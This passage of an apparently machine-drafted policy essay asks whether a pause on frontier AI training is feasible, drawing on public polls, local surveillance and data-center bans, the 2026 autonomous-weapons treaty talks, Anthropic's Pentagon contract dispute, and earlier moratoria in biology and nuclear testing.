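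Mentioning China seems to sway the public less than opponents of a pause might expect. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters chose careful development over rapid development "to stay ahead of countries like China". Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. Its partner in that survey, the Special Competitive Studies Project, exists to strengthen America's position in technology, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about 8 in 10 people in AP-NORC's poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half felt the same about competing with China.

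However, caution and safety rules are easier to support than a halt. None of these pollsters asked whether American companies should stop training while Chinese companies continued, the choice on which Amodei and Lifland disagree. Many people may want both safety and an American lead. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59% thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

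### What people conclude after discussion

A citizens' panel can avoid unconsidered answers because its members hear evidence and debate it before they reach a view. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute set up the Citizens' Biometrics Council, with about 50 members of the public. According to Biometric Update's *It's all about trust when the public discusses biometric surveillance*, they concluded that neither government nor industry had shown it could be trusted to use facial recognition and similar tools on the public. They wanted oversight to cover businesses and all of government, including the police. After months of discussion, they mainly recommended new laws, an independent regulator and minimum standards, which was still closer to reform than to abolition.

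The institute had called for a moratorium the year before it created the council, and whoever runs a panel influences what its members hear. The council was also far too small to represent the country statistically. But its members' emphasis on trust agrees with the Home Office's much larger survey, even though the Home Office had the opposite interest.

There is less evidence of this kind on frontier AI. A panel of 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium discussed AI in 2024, but it drew up broad aims for European policy and did not have to decide whether companies should stop training models. A panel on that question could hear about the downsides of a pause and how China might respond, which a telephone interview is too short to explain.

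### Whether people vote on it

Legislators care less about the opinions people express than about whether those opinions will change a vote. *Voters in Texas city rejects Flock cameras* (Percival, 2026) reports that in November 2026, residents of League City, Texas, voted 25,436 to 21,673 (54% to 46%) against letting police "continue using automated license plate reader cameras". The vote was advisory, but the council had promised to remove or cover the cameras if residents rejected them. Voters in York, Maine, also rejected plate readers, according to *Voters Reject ALPRs and Surveillance Tech at the Ballot Box* (Lipton, 2026). Neither vote concerned facial recognition, but voters in Portland, Maine, approved a ban on city use of it in November 2020. Campaigners can therefore win locally even where national polls favor the police.

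Data centers did even worse on the same day in 2026, when voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Voters approved five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and rejected 13 measures that supported data centers or would have helped to build them. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large developments.

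The 41 measures are not a representative sample of the country. Twenty-one were in Ohio, including four in the town of Wilmington, and measures usually reach the ballot where a dispute already exists. Voters were also deciding about land, water and electricity in their own towns, not about training runs.

There is little evidence that calls for an AI pause changed votes in the midterm elections. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. With the parties nearly tied on trust, few voters had a reason to switch sides over AI alone. Candidates in both parties supported data center pauses, including Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, who backed a one-year moratorium. But Axios reported in August that Democrats likely to run for president in 2028 were avoiding Sanders's call to pause AI.

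Polls of voting intentions can exaggerate how much AI regulation matters to voters. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favors regulation, cites a finding that 76% of voters prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI. A question about AI alone can't show whether those voters would choose that candidate over one they preferred on prices or health care. In a YouGov (2026) survey at the end of May, 38% of Americans expected AI to have little or no effect on their own lives, so they are unlikely to choose a senator because of it.

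## The diplomatic record on banning autonomous weapons

Both camps have campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but governments have discussed one for 13 years without agreeing on any binding rules. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2026) describes these weapons as ones that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The person who switches one on probably does not know whom or what it will hit, or when and where. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) points out that a system that suggests targets and waits for an officer to approve each one is not fully autonomous.

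The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted a protocol in 2003.

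### Two sets of reasons for one demand

Human Rights Watch and other groups launched Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The coalition's website, which published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, lists racial bias, gender and "digital dehumanisation" among its main issues. These concerns resemble the ethics camp's objections to facial recognition, which some of these weapons could use to find their targets. False matches like those that lead to arrests in Detroit could lead to deaths in war. The dehumanisation objection would apply even to a weapon that always hit the right person.

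The safety camp's best-known contribution was the Future of Life Institute's open letter of July 2015, in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They argued that these weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them and terrorists and dictators would buy them through black markets. Buyers could use them to kill many people cheaply or to target one ethnic group. Safety advocates also worry that opposing systems could react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop them.

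Kapoor and Narayanan later started from a similar premise but reached the opposite conclusion about language models, which they thought were too cheap and widespread to contain. A weapons treaty has the advantage that commanders and military courts can enforce it within armies, but it would do much less to stop a gang from arming a drone.

Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk signed the 2015 letter and have since backed a halt to some frontier AI. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind also signed. From the ethics camp, Meredith Whittaker helped organize Google employees in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League asked companies that year to promise not to supply facial analysis for finding people to kill. But human rights and disarmament groups did most of the campaigning against autonomous weapons, much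 as civil liberties groups did against facial recognition. Amnesty International belongs to Stop Killer Robots, according to Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*, and also launched the Ban the Scan campaign against facial recognition.

The two camps could work for the same treaty without agreeing on whether present or future harm mattered more, because autonomous weapons kill people now and could become much more dangerous.

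### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favor prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the others. The ICRC proposes prohibiting weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and weapons that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target, the situations of use, and the area, duration and scale of an attack. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for the same two prohibitions.

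A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would probably be legal under this approach, because its targets are objects and it operates briefly in a small area. A drone that searches a town for men of military age to attack would be illegal, however accurate its software.

The two prohibitions match the two camps' concerns fairly well. The rule against targeting people addresses the objections about dignity and bias, and the rule against unpredictable weapons addresses the fear of losing control. The approach also eases the conflict between abolitionists and reformists, because it permanently bans the weapons abolitionists most oppose and allows the ones reformists consider useful. The facial recognition laws that ban live scanning but allow some searches with a stored photograph work similarly.

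The approach doesn't remove the conflict, because countries still have to agree on which weapons belong in which part. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the experts drafting a text in Geneva had not dealt with weapons that target people. It wanted negotiators to add a ban on these weapons later. Without it, the treaty would mostly regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them.

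### From the first talks to the 2026 vote

The CCW's member countries failed to agree on a treaty at their 2021 review conference, after eight years of debate. Kahn (2021), in *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots*, names the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel among the opponents. Cyprus Mail (2021) reported that the United States had pointed to possible benefits such as precision.

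In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave a group of government experts the modest task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so countries that wanted different things could all accept the word. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, then drafted and redrafted a "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 countries declared it good enough to start negotiations.

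The experts finished in the early hours of September 5, 2026. Their report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch (2026) found that Russia, the United States and other countries had weakened it. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. These deletions hurt both the camp mainly concerned with ethics and the camp mainly concerned with predictability.

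Two other changes narrowed what a treaty might cover. The text dropped its references to design and development, which moved it closer to a ban on use alone that leaves companies free to build the weapons. It also now refers only to international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, instead of all international law. Such a treaty might not cover police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime, when human rights law applies.

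Meanwhile, supporters took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities, with 164 countries voting in favor in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. The 2025 resolution asked the experts to finish their work "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). On October 29, 2026, the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The vote was 163 in favor and five against, with nine abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

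The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions, but those did not call for negotiations, and earlier US administrations had also doubted the need for a treaty.

General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone, and the 163 votes overstate the support for a binding treaty. Campaigners cite several other totals, which measure different things:

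| Countries | Date | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | October 2026 | Negotiations on an instrument that might or might not be binding |
| 130 | By August 2026 | A legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots |
| 98 | Midpoint of the November 2026 conference | A binding instrument, or at least openness to negotiating one |
| 76 | September 2026 | Moving to negotiations, including 70 members of the CCW |

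The count of 98 may also be slightly too high. Stop Killer Robots describes all of these countries as supporters in its headline, but Jurist says the figure covers countries "supporting or open to" a binding instrument. Even the lowest total includes more than half of the convention's 128 members.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, with several proposals for a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 30 days over two years.

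Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that it blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates had to negotiate informally. Varella (2024) reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that Russia had used similar tactics at the convention's 2024 meeting.

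Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a "framework protocol" replaced the plain protocol that most countries wanted, though hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was. Supporters then dropped the word "protocol".

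Under the draft at around 2 a.m. on Saturday, countries would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still refused. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The members agreed to this version. A group of experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

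Løvold wants a treaty, and his publisher, the philanthropic group Lex International, has criticized opponents of one. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, also told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

Two EU diplomats told Politico that five countries besides Russia and the United States resisted binding rules: the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel. Of those five, only Israel had voted against the UN resolution three weeks earlier. France wanted a document with binding and nonbinding parts. Some of the strongest supporters of a treaty, including Brazil and Austria, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to Stanciuc.

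### The American argument

The United States wanted five more years of expert work on a nonbinding instrument. In a November 4 working paper, summarized by Edwards, it argued that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has established that they are inherently indiscriminate. It also argued that governments can adopt and update nonbinding rules faster than a treaty, and that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the countries that ratified it.

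The argument about speed is hard to reconcile with the United States' request for five years to write voluntary guidelines, since Schialer's plan would have produced a draft treaty in two. The point about separate regimes is stronger, because a treaty without the leading military powers would mainly bind countries with fewer of these weapons, although it could still discourage companies from selling them.

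The American paper also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. For instance, a guided weapon that recognizes a tank might be less likely to hit a nearby house than an unguided shell. The ICRC answers that civilians have suffered widespread and indiscriminate devastation in the most technologically advanced recent wars. Neither argument settles the question, because the paper relies on how militaries describe their own practice, and the ICRC compares whole wars, in which commanders' decisions may matter more than the type of weapon.

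The United States also has a military interest in remaining free to develop and use autonomous weapons. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

### Reactions and other routes to a treaty

The two camps reacted to the result in almost the same way. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it "an empty agreement that will drag out discussions for years". Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay "puts civilians and humanity at risk". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

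The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (statement reprinted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument, when previously they could only formulate elements of one. But Russia or the United States can still block the draft in 2028, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

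The convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, any member can propose a protocol, and the UN must convene a conference if a majority of members (now 65) agree. The 70 members that supported negotiations in September would have been enough, but some of them may have been unwilling to negotiate without the main military powers, including the United States and Russia.

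Supporters could also write a treaty outside the convention. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that In den Bosch raised this possibility as a risk in March 2026. It also noted that several European countries had recently left the treaty banning landmines because of threats from Russia. Countries that feel threatened by a neighbor with autonomous weapons may be equally reluctant to give up their own.

### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

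Without a treaty, companies can still refuse to let their products control weapons, as Anthropic tried to do in 2026. The terms of its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree.

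Amodei refused the day before the deadline. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that current AI was not reliable enough to control them. Anthropic's limit on weapons was therefore closer to a moratorium than a ban, because better models could end it. By contrast, his objection to mass surveillance resembled the one behind San Francisco's ban. He worried that AI could combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, which becomes easier as the technology improves.

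President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally applies to suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. It said the agreement included similar limits, but it accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

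The dispute is better evidence than the facial recognition moratoria of 2020 that an AI company will keep a costly promise. Amazon gave up a few police customers, whereas Anthropic risked much of its government business. But the result was similar, because the customer found another supplier. A weapon may still be deployed after one company refuses to let its models be used in it.

The Pentagon also had a reasonable objection about authority. Elected governments normally set military policy, and a supplier that can veto a lawful operation has a power that voters did not give it. But a company is usually free to decline a contract, and Congress had not passed a law against fully autonomous weapons. The department's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban these weapons, and the department can rewrite it. Without the contract limits,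 the Pentagon would largely have set the limits on its own weapons, a position the United States also defended in Geneva.

### Agreement between the camps and between states

The two camps had compatible demands on autonomous weapons within two years of the first campaign, and neither had to give anything up to support a treaty. They disagreed much more about the 2023 pause letter, partly because many in the ethics camp thought a pause would serve other people's priorities.

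That agreement did not produce a treaty. It may have helped increase the number of countries that supported one, although the spread of armed drones in Ukraine could also explain the increase. The number of supporters mattered less than the voting rule and the interests of the countries with the most advanced weapons. Resolving the disputes between the camps in the frontier AI debate would remove one obstacle to a pause, but the governments and companies that want to keep training frontier models would still have to agree or lose the power to refuse.

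## Whether earlier bans show that a frontier AI pause is feasible

Advocates of a pause can point to about twenty American cities that refused to use facial recognition while companies were selling it profitably elsewhere. Opponents can point out that New Orleans reversed its ban within two years, Virginia replaced its ban after one, and police in San Francisco and Austin had neighboring departments run searches for them. A skeptic could reply that police departments and frontier laboratories have too little in common for these bans to show whether a pause is feasible.

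The city bans are good evidence against the idea that nobody can refuse AI, but the cities were only refusing to buy facial recognition software. San Francisco's police lost some leads, and no rival city gained from this. The sellers kept their other customers and continued improving their software. A frontier AI pause would stop developers from building more advanced systems, and a country that paused alone might fall behind a military rival.

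Earlier bans are weak evidence that a frontier AI pause could not be enforced, since a frontier training run is much harder to hide than an officer's facial recognition search. They are stronger evidence that a pause might not last. In New Orleans, a rise in murders was enough to end a ban on facial recognition, which then proved of little use. A pause would mean giving up far more, so the pressure to end it would probably be greater.

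The skeptic is therefore right that facial recognition bans can't show whether a frontier AI pause is feasible. A pause would be easier to monitor than a facial recognition ban but harder to sustain, and no city's experience shows which difference matters more. Earlier pauses in biology and weapons are better evidence, because some of them involved rivals with much to lose.

### Four earlier cases

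Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumor virus, and a colleague worried that they could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. On July 26, 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

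Many scientists protested the seven-month pause, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued those rules in July 1976. They required more protection for riskier experiments, such as airlocks, or bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

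AI researchers have no equally trusted way to contain a dangerous model. The biologists also had less to lose. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique during the pause, but hardly any businesses depended on the experiments, and the biotechnology company Genentech was not founded until 1976. NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules.

The nuclear test moratorium is a closer match for a pause that included both the United States and China. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how all three held last-minute tests that September and October. The halt then lasted from November 1958 to September 1961, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

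The three governments meant to negotiate a permanent ban but could not agree on inspections. Experts from both sides had concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States also wanted inspectors to visit sites where a tremor might have been a test. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought the inspectors would be spies and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. A government that is behind in AI might keep inspectors out of its data centers for the same reason.

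American military leaders pressed to resume testing, and officials worried that the Soviets were already doing so in secret, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. On August 30, 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. A Soviet negotiator explained that his country could not let the United States keep its lead. President Kennedy ordered underground tests six days after the announcement. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, nearly as many as the 231 that they and Britain had exploded in the atmosphere from 1953 to 1958.

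An AI pause could fail in similar ways. Companies might rush to finish large training runs before it began, and the country that was behind would have a reason to leave, because a freeze preserves its rival's lead. Still, the nuclear test moratorium lasted 34 months, while the 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six. In 1963 the same governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, though France and China did not join. They avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests legal, and underground testing became routine.

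The ban on blinding laser weapons has lasted much longer. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. It took effect in July 1998, and a UN treaty record lists 109 parties to it. The protocol provides for no inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even so, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) found that no party had ever broken the protocol and that no country had used such a weapon in war.

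Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. The lasers were close to large-scale production, according to the Acronym Institute, and an article published by the ICRC (2019) suggests that the prospect of real sales helped the campaign by ending "a certain indifference" among governments. If so, advocates of an AI pause may find it easier to win support now than in 2023, when the danger seemed further away.

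Crootof doubts that the ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent, because armies gave up so little. They could still temporarily dazzle enemy soldiers or kill them. Breaches would also be easy to prove from the victims' injuries. Autonomy is harder to detect because, as Communications of the ACM points out, an army can add it to many weapons and then hide it. A training run falls between the two, since outsiders can see a large data center but not what it is computing.

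Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen better at causing disease, partly to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped funding some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). Three years later the department issued a framework for reviewing risky projects, and the pause ended the same day, as announced in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).

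The government could enforce this pause by withholding funds, but private and foreign laboratories remained free to continue. The framework did not end the argument, and CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts still did not know, for instance, how scientists should publish dangerous results. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* notes that the field had already been through a year-long moratorium on H5N1 bird flu research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding.

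The table compares these cases with facial recognition bans and a training pause.

| Measure | Who has to stop | Would outsiders notice a breach? | What they can do instead | Cost of stopping alone | Harm visible at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75 | A small field of scientists | Probably, through colleagues and publications | Other experiments | Discoveries and prestige | None | Kept; guidelines replaced it |
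| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Three governments | Yes, except for small underground tests | Rely on existing designs | Possibly military superiority | Illness from fallout | Kept for 34 months, then collapsed |
| Blinding laser ban, since 1995 | Armed forces and arms suppliers | Yes, from injuries | Temporary dazzlers and other weapons | Little | Hardly any, but the effects were well understood | No known breach by 2015 |
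| Gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–17 | Laboratories that want US federal money | Usually, from grant records | Other virus research | Discoveries made elsewhere | Laboratory accidents, but no known outbreak from this work | A review process replaced it |
| City facial recognition bans, since 2019 | Thousands of police officers | Rarely | Other detective work | Some leads | Unequal error rates; wrongful arrests became known later | Mostly still in force; some breaches and repeals |
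| Frontier training pause | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Yes for large runs, no for research | Use existing models; train narrow ones | Possibly the lead in a major industry and in military technology | Attacks by AI agents, but no catastrophe | Brief voluntary halts only |

### What made restraint last

A training pause most resembles the nuclear moratorium in the number of parties and in what a country would lose by stopping alone. Six cases are too few to establish which feature matters most, but research on a larger number of weapons also finds that countries rarely give up something very useful. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts at restraint from ancient rules against poison to the modern treaties on landmines. Countries have mostly stopped using chemical weapons, but they have kept nuclear weapons, which are more horrible,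 because they are far more useful.

Scharre and Lamberth found that agreements are easier to reach when there are few parties. The United States and the Soviet Union complied with several complicated treaties despite their hostility. Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference, since countries complied mainly out of fear that a rival would respond in kind if they broke it. These findings suggest that a pause is unlikely while governments expect frontier AI to give them a decisive advantage, but that two governments could make a pause work if both came to fear frontier AI more than they wanted it.

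Carlsmith uses an invented example to show how that could happen. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, the country has good reason to race too. But if the rival is waiting, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, which probably outweighs the benefit of winning. Each country would then keep to a pause as long as it trusted the other to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

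The conclusion depends on what leaders believe about the risk. A leader who put the risk of extinction at 1% would probably race whatever the rival did, and Carlsmith accepts that some leaders may think this way. Khrushchev resumed nuclear testing even though he knew how destructive the weapons were.

Commercial value can be easier to resist than military value. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* discusses three candidates: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. Geoengineering might cool the planet for $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits worth a thousand times that cost. American safety rules have made nuclear power about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge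 trials, which deliberately infect volunteers, might have made COVID-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier.

Strong social norms helped to prevent or limit all three, often along with regulators who expected blame for approving something harmful but little credit for approving something good. But most of the benefits would have gone to the public. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, for example. AI companies can charge for their models, which makes AI much more tempting to the people who would have to hold back.

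AI Impacts also found that limiting the use of a technology slows its development, because builders learn from each project how to lower their costs. A ban on use could therefore slow frontier AI if it took away enough customers. Twenty cities that refuse facial recognition are far too small a market to have that effect.

### Remembered and forgotten cases

Any list of past restraint depends on what historians recorded. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because they remember dangerous weapons and forget those nobody built. For example, governments considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans for radioactive "death dust". Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment,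 though many still need investigation.

But 160 cases do not give a success rate, because nobody has counted the failures. The rate would be high if people had seriously tried to stop 200 technologies, but low if they had tried to stop 5,000. Failures may also be hard to count, since a petition that achieved nothing may leave even less of a record than a canceled weapon. Some apparent successes may have had nothing to do with restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of gasoline cars, but poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation.

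The same problem affects facial recognition. Campaigners can list the cities that passed bans, but there is no comparable list of cities where councilors considered a ban and dropped it. A fair test would begin with every technology that legislators proposed to restrict in, say, the 1970s, and find out what happened to each.

Maas does not expect AI to be easy to restrain. Restraint was more likely when a technology took many years to earn money, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI companies can sell each new model, and several compete. Public dislike may now be the most favorable of the three conditions for a pause, because many Americans think AI is moving too fast.

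### Whether AI is too cheap to contain

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in AI Snake Oil that language models are too cheap to contain. They are right about copying or adapting a released model, which a pause on frontier training would not stop. But building the next frontier model is still so expensive that only a few companies can do it.

That advantage shrinks every year. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years and less than $6 million in five, even if chips got no cheaper. If the leaders paused, a group with a tenth of their compute could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains, but AI systems that do research might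 speed them up.

"Too cheap to contain" therefore describes old capabilities better than new ones. Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could use compute controls to hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts they could do so for decades. Research is much easier to hide than a data center, and he points out that the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned it.

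Facial recognition software is also cheap and widespread, yet city bans seem to have prevented many searches. They worked by restricting officers who answer to a city, without trying to eliminate the software. Low cost is therefore a bigger problem for rules on who may have a technology than for rules on how public bodies may use it.

### Lessons for designing a pause

Police under facial recognition bans got matches from neighboring forces and from a private camera network. Germany used a similar gap in the First World War, when it released poison gas from canisters because an 1899 declaration had banned projectiles filled with it. A company under a training pause might pay a contractor or a foreign partner to train a model for it. The pause should therefore forbid companies from obtaining such a model as well as from training one, much as Boston forbids its officials from obtaining facial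 recognition matches.

The New Orleans police department decided that sending someone a photograph to search was not a "use" of facial recognition. A pause on training would have the same problem unless it specified whether "training" included reinforcement learning, further training of old models, and distillation. Amodei's waiting period would need an even more careful definition of "use", because a new model can help build its successor by writing code, grading answers or producing data.

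Scharre and Lamberth think rules about new weapons last longer when they concern a weapon's purpose, as the blinding laser ban does, rather than technical details that may change. Inspectors would find it difficult to check purpose, but they can at least estimate compute. A pause could combine a compute limit with a broader clause against evading it.

The murders in New Orleans and the Berlin crisis both created pressure to end a restriction quickly. A war, or a rumor that a rival had secretly resumed training, might do the same to an AI pause. Lawmakers could decide in advance what to allow in an emergency, as the EU did for urgent live facial recognition searches. A narrow exception can make repeal less tempting, though it would not restrain a government that thought it was about to lose a war.

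The two pauses in biology ended after people completed a definite task, a conference in one case and a review framework in the other. "Broad scientific consensus" on superintelligence is not a task anyone can complete. Carlsmith warns against demanding near certainty, because people keep dying of causes that safe superintelligence might prevent, and other catastrophes remain possible. In his simplified model, which gives substantial weight to future generations, delay is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

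He would prefer a system that approves each new stage of development when it is safe enough. Within one country, a regulator could review a company's secrets without passing them to competitors. An international body would find this much harder, because American officials would expect Chinese reviewers to take what they learned home, and Chinese officials would worry about American reviewers in the same way. The biologists at Asilomar, by contrast, could discuss their experiments openly, with 16 journalists in the room.
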